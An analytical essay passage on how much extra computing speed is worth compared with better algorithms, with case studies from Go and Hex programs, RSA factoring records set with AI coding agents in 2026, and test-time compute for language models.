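AlphaGo Zero's network alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat a professional using 176 processors and a large search. After training, a single evaluation by the network provided most of the value of that search. But search still added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero. It had five seconds per move, enough for up to about 20,000 simulations, so each tenfold increase in search added about 500 points on average.

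AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. At 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, AlphaGo Lee would have needed about 760,000 times more computing power to catch up. AlphaGo Zero also used a twelfth as many TPUs, so if the chips were equally fast, its compute-equivalent gain during play was about nine million-fold.

That estimate is very sensitive to the rate of 246. Raising the rate by its standard error of 24 points lowers the estimate from 760,000 to about 230,000, and reducing the rate by the same amount raises the estimate to about 3.3 million. Using a rate from a single program changes it much more. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that searching 50 times more positions adds about 834 points to KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. At that rate,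 about 490 points for a tenfold increase, AlphaGo Lee would have needed only about 900 times more computing power.

Both rates come from programs other than AlphaGo Lee. Thompson's covers nearly thirty years of very different programs, while KataGo's comes from games between versions of the same program, which tend to exaggerate differences. If AlphaGo Lee's returns from search flattened out as Stockfish 8's did, even a million times more computing power might not have been enough. The safest conclusion is that the new method was worth at least several hundred times more computing power, and perhaps a million times or more.

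The two rating scales may not be directly comparable. Thompson's comes from European human ranks and DeepMind's from its internal tournaments, and Wang and colleagues consider such scales only broadly similar. If the lead is 1,446 points, the weaker program should win about one game in 4,000, so a hundred games could not confirm the lead directly. The chips may also have differed in speed. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute AlphaGo's growing efficiency to better hardware as well as better algorithms.

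These comparisons also leave out training. By the same arithmetic as before, the 40-day run used about 74 years of thinking time. *Search-contempt* (2025) suggests that training AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, probably cost tens of millions of dollars. DeepMind had to pay this only once, while a program that relies on search pays again for every move. (Costs have fallen a long way since then, as Braun's $43 chess network shows.)

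Human engineers also supplied a large part of the insight, through improvements to the network's design that AlphaGo's search did not find. Silver and colleagues trained networks of four designs on the same set of games and gave each the same search. A newer type of network with shortcuts between its layers added over 600 points. Using one network for both choosing moves and predicting the winner added about 600 more.

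Better judgement can also make extra speed more valuable. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) found that AlphaZero gained more from additional thinking time than Stockfish did in chess or Elmo did in shogi. But these programs used different methods. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo networks of different strengths and found that extra search helped them about equally, so a better network kept roughly the same lead at every level of search.

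### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, concluded from histories like these that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from someone who applies search and learning on a much larger scale. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that can't.

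Go supports Sutton's argument. Decades of hand-written Go knowledge produced only amateur programs. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and had some hand-made descriptions of the position. AlphaGo Zero had neither and won their match 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero's long training run and enlarged network may account for some of its lead, so the match wasn't a perfect test, but Sutton could fairly count their effect in his favour too.

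KataGo, however, surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the graphics-processor time (Wu 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). ELF took about 74 years of processor time to train, and KataGo surpassed it after about 1.4.

Some of KataGo's improvements would work in many games. For example, it makes a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, so it finishes more games and its network has more results to learn from. Other improvements are specific to Go. AlphaZero learns only whether it won or lost, but KataGo's network also has to predict who will own each point on the board at the end, so when it loses it can learn directly which area it misjudged. KataGo also receives a hand-made map of the stones that a ladder could capture. Wu concluded that AlphaZero had succeeded without game-specific knowledge but was "far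 from obsoleting" such knowledge.

A researcher who ignored all of KataGo's improvements could have waited for cheaper hardware instead. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.5 times a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, matching a fiftyfold saving would take nearly ten years. That is short compared with the seventy years of research Sutton was looking back on, but long for anyone trying to forecast when a dangerous ability will arrive.

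More search isn't always the best use of computation during training either. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9 × 9 Go with a fixed total number of simulations. AlphaZero learned most efficiently with only about eight simulations a move, because longer searches allowed fewer updates to the network. On the same budget, a newer method, KLENT, did substantially better than AlphaZero at its best setting.

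Sutton's bitter lesson is that computation beats human knowledge of a subject once somebody has a method that can use the computation. This can sound like the speed thesis, but it is a narrower claim. Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo Zero's loop were algorithmic insights, and without them the same hardware would have played Go badly. Sutton is probably right that hand-built knowledge tends to lose in the long run, but that doesn't mean a fixed program will keep improving if somebody runs it faster.

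### KataGo's blind spot

A program that learns only from its own games can miss things that never come up in them. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The program could query a copy of KataGo's network, while KataGo could not adapt to it.

Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it wins against KataGo by getting the program to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

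| Positions KataGo examines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo plays better than any human when it examines only about 128 positions per move. When it examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most of its games to an opponent that examined 600. Knowledge of one flaw in KataGo therefore more than offset a 17,000-fold disadvantage in search.

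More search did help. By the Elo formula, the fall from 97% to 72% is a gain of about 460 points against this opponent, or roughly 135 for each tenfold increase in search, which is less than a third of what KataGo normally gains. This comparison is rough because the last two rates in the table come from only 50 games each. KataGo also ran 1,024 parallel threads at the highest setting, which may have made its search somewhat less efficient.

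Search relies on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misevaluates ring-shaped groups, the same error recurs throughout the tree, and the search may correct it only when it reaches the capture. A person can learn the idea much more easily. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

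Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. In every case, an attacker that exploited ring-shaped groups still did well when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the new attacker won 56% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues put a defender through nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers, and the last attacker won 42%.
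- They also built a program around a Transformer designed for images, in case KataGo's type of network was to blame, and the attacker won 78%.

Search was a good defence against some other attacks. One attacker beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training a defender against any one fixed attack also took fairly little compute. It was harder to teach the defender a general idea that would cover the next variation, and neither more search nor more training of the same kind reliably did that.

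### Hex: measuring the trade on boards of different sizes

AlphaGo Zero is a single example, and few researchers could afford to repeat it hundreds of times. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) studied the same kind of learning more cheaply using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the problem harder one row at a time.

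He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved about 2,800 snapshots during training, and each snapshot played every other snapshot for the same board size 1,024 times. He set the top of the scale using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time in total.

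On every board, the best results followed a similar curve. Small amounts of training compute gave random play. Above a certain threshold, ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, and then they levelled off at perfect play. Jones measured four features of these curves:

- On the rising part, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points.
- Each extra row multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.
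- Each extra row multiplied the compute needed to do any better than random by four.
- Each extra row added about 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play.

At 500 points for a tenfold increase in training compute, a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that it matches a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins that game exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps each Hex program has, in effect, a number of strategies proportional to its compute, and the program with the best strategy wins. Jones treats the match as no more than a suggestive coincidence.

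Because each extra row multiplies the training needed by about seven, a machine k times faster can reach perfect play on a board with log k / log 7 more rows in the same training time. A thousandfold speed-up adds about 3.5 rows, and a millionfold speed-up about seven. Reaching perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years, though the 19 × 19 estimate extends the trend far beyond anything Jones tested.

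These returns are poor, but far better than those of exhaustive search. Enlarging the board from 9 × 9 to 10 × 10 adds 19 cells. Each can be empty or hold a piece of either colour, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^19, more than a billion. The learning program needs only seven times as much compute. The compute it needs still grows exponentially with the number of rows, but much more slowly, because it never has to consider most of those arrangements.

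### Trading training for search

Jones also varied how much each trained 9 × 9 program searched before moving, from 1 position to 512. With ten times more training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position.

Whether that trade saves compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose the original training uses as much compute as a million moves. Ten times as much training adds the compute of nine million of those moves, and each move then needs a fifteenth as much. The extra training saves compute overall only after about 9.6 million moves. Someone who needs one very good answer would do better to take an existing program and run a longer search. This favours the speed thesis in cases where a single success would do the damage.

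Extra search can also make up for only so much missing training, because each program's improvement from search followed an S-shaped curve that eventually leveled off. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could be exchanged so easily, since he had expected search to take much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

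Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes. He had also wondered whether ratings would jump at some point, as if a program had suddenly grasped a key idea, or whether such ideas would appear only on boards above a certain size, but he saw neither. Smooth curves like these would make a dangerous ability easier to predict. But Jones warns that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, which has simple rules. Accounts of AlphaGo Zero's learning differ. Silver and colleagues describe it as smooth, while *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes large improvements over short periods of training, followed by plateaus.

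### Other games scale differently

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. Ratings again rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute until the agents approached perfect play. But ten times the compute added only about 220 points, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. At that rate, an agent trained with twice as much compute as its opponent has an expected score of 59%.

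The slope was the same in both games, although a Connect Four player has at most 7 options and a Pentago player as many as 288. The branching factor evidently doesn't determine how much a learning program gains from more compute, though it severely limits an exhaustive search. Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope was so much steeper in Hex. They suggest that the games may differ, or that Jones gained something by making his networks deeper as well as wider.

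Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size grows with the amount of training compute. If their pattern applies to Go, AlphaGo Zero's network may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it. But a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position. When Neumann and Gros limited compute during play, the largest networks performed worse than the trend predicted because they had little compute left for search.

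Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks of many sizes on two other games, checkers and Oware (a traditional African game of capturing seeds). In both, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros traced the problem in Oware to the way its games end. The board empties as players capture seeds, so many different games finish in the same few positions. During training, large networks kept improving at judging these endings, which even an unguided search can handle. They also lost some of what they had learned about openings, where good judgement matters most. The extra compute improved the program where it hardly needed improvement, and correcting that would require changing the training method.

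## Factoring large numbers: faster machines against better mathematics

Extra speed makes a game-playing program gradually stronger, but it helps an attack on an encryption key only if it lets the attack recover the key in time. For keys that depend on factoring, mathematicians can estimate how much speed that takes. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, such as 3 and 11 for 33.

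### Why factoring protects messages

A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. The encryption scheme RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, relies on this difference.

Suppose Alice picks the primes 3 and 11. She publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To find her secret exponent, she subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 2 × 10 = 20, then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. She gets 7. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who knows only 33 and 3 has to factor 33 to find the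 secret exponent. Factoring 33 is easy, but the usual RSA key today is 2,048 bits (binary digits) long, or 617 decimal digits.

Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke* points out that checking a proposed factor takes one division. Factoring therefore belongs to NP. Nobody has proved that it lies outside P, and most experts doubt that it is NP-complete, so a fast factoring method could exist even if P and NP differ.

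### Three ways to factor a number

The obvious method, trial division, tries each possible divisor in turn. The smaller factor of an n-bit number can have up to n/2 bits, so the work grows as 2^(n/2), as Lawrence explains in *quadratic sieve*. The work doubles with every two bits added to the number.

The quadratic sieve, from 1981, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. To factor 1,649:

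1. Square some numbers just above its square root and subtract 1,649. From 41² this leaves 32, and from 43² it leaves 200.
2. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is, because 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649, the same is true of 114² and 80².
4. The difference of those squares, (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

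For a large target, the hard part is finding the right leftovers to multiply together. The program collects many leftovers that break down entirely into small primes, then solves a huge system of equations to find a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times. The work grows roughly as

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

where N is the number to be factored, ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e to the power x.

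The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, follows the same plan but works in two number systems at once. The numbers it has to break down are much smaller, so a larger share of them split into small primes. Its cost is roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. This grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial.

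In 1994 a team factored a 129-digit number with the quadratic sieve. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reported that the number field sieve had factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time.

### How much work a longer key adds

For an 829-bit number N, ln N is 574.6 and ln ln N is 6.354, so the exponent in the number field sieve's formula is 54.84. For an 896-bit number, the exponent is 56.74. The difference is 1.90, and e to the power 1.90 is about 6.7, so factoring the longer number should take about 6.7 times as much work.

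| Key length in bits | Increase in work |
|---|---|
| 829 to 862 | 2.6 times |
| 829 to 896 | 6.7 times |
| 829 to 1,024 | 200 times |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 1.2 billion times |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 840 billion times |

The formula drops lower-order terms, which become less important only as numbers get very large. It is therefore better for comparing two similar sizes than for predicting an absolute running time, and the last two rows could be off by a sizeable factor. It does well for short steps. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 829-bit record, told Scientific American that he expected an 862-bit number to take roughly three times as much computation, while the formula gives 2.6 times.

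The formula also used to depend on unproven assumptions about how often the sieve finds suitable numbers. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Google Research published AI-generated papers in November 2026 that prove the formula without these assumptions. The papers do not make factoring faster.

These factoring methods are why RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit RSA key is about as secure as a 74-bit key for a cipher that an attacker can break only by trying every key.

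### The records of September 2026

Schneier (2020) reports in *RSA-250 Factored* that the 829-bit record, set in 2020, took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. Tens of thousands of machines shared the work over a few months. Collecting numbers that split into small primes, which separate machines can do with little communication, took 2,450 core-years. Solving the resulting equations took the other 250.

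The record then stood for more than six years and fell twice in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one, and published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026). (The names are confusing because RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits while RSA-896 has 896 bits.)

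Both used the number field sieve. They started from CADO-NFS, the free software behind the 2020 record, and had AI coding agents adapt it to graphics processors (GPUs), which do far more arithmetic per dollar than ordinary processors. Lu's agents were copies of Devin, Cognition's own product. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical report, the agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000, and finished in around two weeks.

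Weis used Anthropic's Claude. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Claude also managed the computation, which ran as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of Weis's post.

The agents did not contribute a better algorithm. Lu stressed that the result was not a new mathematical attack, and Weis said the work had not meaningfully improved the number field sieve's running time. The computing time used is consistent with both statements. According to the formula for the sieve's running time, Weis's number should have taken 2.6 times as much work as Lu's, and it took about 2.2 times as many GPU-days. The two may have used different GPUs, so the close agreement is partly luck, but an algorithmic advance would probably have caused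 a much larger departure from the formula.

The agents did provide skilled programming that made a known method run with less computing time. Lu estimates that the collecting stage now takes about a tenth of the computing time it took with the best earlier public software. Starting from 829 bits, a tenfold saving on the whole job would make it possible to factor numbers about 80 bits longer, which is enough to account for both records.

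Some of that saving had probably been available for years. If the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it grew about thirteenfold between the 2020 record and September 2026. That is more than the 6.7-fold increase needed to reach 896 bits, but somebody had to rewrite the software for the newer hardware. Progress was fast once the agents had made this easier. By December, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, listed a third challenge number, of 895 bits, factored with the same approach that year.

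### The same machines with older methods

Weis's figure of 30 GPU-years can be used to measure how much computing time the number field sieve saves. *cuda-mpqs*, by Heinrichs and Januszewski, describes a version of the quadratic sieve that runs entirely on GPUs. In July 2026 it factored a 512-bit number in about 700 GPU-hours. The middle row of the next table scales up from that result using the quadratic sieve's formula. The top row is based on the generous assumption that a GPU can try a trillion divisors a second.

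| Method | Bits within reach of 30 GPU-years | With 1,000× speed | With 1,000,000× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 139 | 159 | 179 |
| Quadratic sieve | 630 | 780 | 950 |
| Number field sieve | 896 | 1,170 | 1,480 |

The quadratic sieve would need a speed-up of about 110,000, far more than a thousandfold, to factor the number that Weis factored. That is the number field sieve's compute-equivalent gain at 896 bits. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the two programs may have run on different GPUs and experts have spent much longer optimising the number field sieve. The number field sieve's advantage grows with the size of the number, just as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

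The history supports a large figure. Researchers first factored the same 512-bit number in 1999, using the number field sieve on the computers of the time. Nobody factored it with the quadratic sieve until 27 years later, on much faster hardware, though few people had a reason to try.

The gains since RSA's invention are larger still. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years on an imaginary machine that did one multiplication every nanosecond. The team that factored the 129-digit number in 1994 calculated that the same machine, using a method from the 1980s, would have a fair chance of factoring their number in two months. They suspected that Rivest's estimate was ten times too high, but even after that correction, better mathematics made factoring about 24 quadrillion times faster.

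Faster hardware helps more in factoring than in an exhaustive search. Each thousandfold speed-up adds about 20 bits to the length of number that trial division can factor, but around 300 bits for the number field sieve, so the better method also makes faster hardware more useful. Even with the sieve, a speed-up adds to that length rather than multiplying it, which is why defenders can keep ahead by using longer keys.

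### What defenders can plan for

A 1,024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, or 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu used, that work would cost around $28 million, and 2,048 GPUs would finish it in a little over five months. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets. Most of the internet has abandoned them, but some old devices still use them.

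The cost of factoring a 1,024-bit RSA key may already have fallen. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor these keys and forge signatures made with them. This involved improving the method, not only running the old software faster. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

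By the formula, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years. If computation gets 1.5 times cheaper every year and nobody improves the method, then in about 50 years breaking one will cost as much as breaking a 1,024-bit key does now. A defender who wants longer protection can double the key length again, to 4,096 bits. Using the key then takes roughly eight times as much computation, while an attacker with the number field sieve needs 840 billion times as much.

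This arithmetic fails if the attacker has a method that requires much less extra work as keys get longer. Such a method already exists in theory. In 1994 Peter Shor found a factoring algorithm for quantum computers, which exploit quantum physics to do some calculations in far fewer steps. The number of steps it needs grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length makes the attack only about eight times harder, which is no more than the increase in the user's own work.

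No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to run Shor's algorithm on a real encryption key, but better methods keep reducing the size of the machine required. Google's estimate for a 2,048-bit key fell from 20 million quantum bits in 2019 to under a million in 2025. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* attributes part of the reduction to calculating an approximate answer instead of an exact one. The first version of that idea used 1,000 times as many operations as earlier methods, and Google's researchers reduced that to twice as many.

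Longer RSA keys offer little protection against a quantum computer, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 US agencies told organisations to move to those post-quantum standards faster, because AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". According to Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the agencies' call the same day in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

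Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic 2026) reported that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

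Stone reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw no immediate threat. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research did not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it isn't publicly known whether the findings relate to factoring. They also haven't said how much computation the models used. A weaker model might or might not have found the same flaws given more time. The announcement is strong evidence that AI can find new mathematical weaknesses in working cryptography, but it doesn't show how much speed contributed.

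Defenders had far more warning of the September records than of the December findings. Anyone with the formula and a list of GPU prices could have calculated years earlier that breaking an 896-bit key was becoming affordable. The December weaknesses had been there all along, but no such calculation could have predicted them, and defenders were warned only because the discoverers chose to tell the government before anyone else.

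Switching to different mathematics helps only if the new mathematics is sound. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack affected no working system. The joint statement says that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and newer schemes have survived fewer attempts.

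New keys also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied. Someone who recorded encrypted traffic in 2020 can store it until an attack becomes practical. If faster hardware were the only danger, the sender could have chosen a key long enough to keep the message secret for fifty years. But a new factoring method could expose it at any time.

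## Language models given more time to think

Anyone factoring an RSA number can recognise the right answer at once, but many of the tasks people give language models are much harder to check. This limits the benefit of test-time compute, the computation a finished model spends on one problem, because extra answers are of little use to someone who can't tell which are right.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

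A model can spend extra computation on one long attempt, in which it writes out more reasoning, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. This takes serial computation. It can also make many separate attempts at the same problem, which can run in parallel, but then something has to choose among the answers.

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of being right, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

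1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 693,000 |

If a model has a small probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of solving it. A better model that raises p from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 10,000 on that problem, assuming both models use the same compute per attempt. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

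Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into this formula is a mistake, as Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem in half the benchmark and no chance of solving the rest. Its average accuracy is 10%, for which the formula predicts 65% success after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

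A wide spread of problem difficulty can also produce log-linear scaling. If a benchmark has about as many problems with a success chance per attempt between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on down, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly the same number of new problems. The curve flattens once only impossible problems remain.

Roberts and colleagues used the formula to ask how large a model should be if people will run it many times on each problem. A model a hundredth of the size can make about a hundred attempts with the computation the larger model uses for one, though each attempt is less likely to succeed. They fitted curves to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters. For repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than under the usual rule. But they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right,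 which assumes somebody can pick out the right one.

### What an imperfect check does to the odds

A proof checker for formal mathematics accepts only valid proofs, so a model can keep generating attempts until one passes. Most checks are less reliable. For example, a programmer's tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

Suppose a check passes every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

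p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a check passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 99% of the answers that pass are right. If it is right 1% of the time, about half are, and if it is right once in a million attempts, about one in 10,000 is. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't change the proportion of passing answers that are right.

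Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used a much more thorough set of tests to find faulty programs that had passed the original tests in two sets of short programming tasks. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded fractions to whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs. For some of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were less reliable than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited attempts could not have closed the gap.

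Stroebl and colleagues then supposed that accepting a right answer earned 1 point, that accepting a wrong one lost 4, and that computation was free. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models compared. A model usually solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. These models are now old, and current ones would get far more of the tasks right. The ceiling still applies to any model that relies on an imperfect check, although a better check would raise it.

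When there is no way to check the answers, the usual method is to take the most common one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time.

### What larger budgets bought in 2026

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of much larger token budgets, which limit how much text a model may read and write on one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The table shows the results on five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the others, spreads each gain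 evenly over the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 jobs at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
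| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers within an attempt. In half the attempts, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. When the text grew too long for the model to handle, a summary replaced the earlier part.

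McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The scores measure whether a model could find a right answer, not whether it would have settled on it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

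Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but the token budget rose by just 37%, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The rate of 9 points for a tenfold increase in budget is a guess from that small rise. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models had levelled off, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, each worth 8 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained a lot beyond the usual budget, but without feedback five of the six had levelled off before 5 million tokens.

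All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing about 600 times more added almost nothing, possibly because more reasoning cannot supply medical knowledge that a model lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that their general-purpose set-up may have suited the task badly, or that the grading model may have been unable to detect further improvement. On the study's cyber attack tasks, scores were still rising for most models, much as on TerminalBench.

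AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports much more favourable results on the software tasks, with a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The difference comes mainly from the baseline. Published tests of these benchmarks usually limit time or the number of turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that these limits allow 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The paper counts only gains above the top of each range, while the blog post also counts the large gains below it.

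The blog post's percentages are probably also relative increases, not percentage points. The post reports a 22% gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 1 million tokens upwards, but the paper reports a gain of only 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 tokens. A score that gives credit for any right answer can't fall as the budget grows, so the gain in points can't be larger over the narrower range.

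Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing the model to submit more than one answer raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. A programmer can often get this feedback by running the code, but someone with a new academic question usually has no one to tell them whether their answer is right.

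McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the budget. The ten counted as a success if any of them succeeded.

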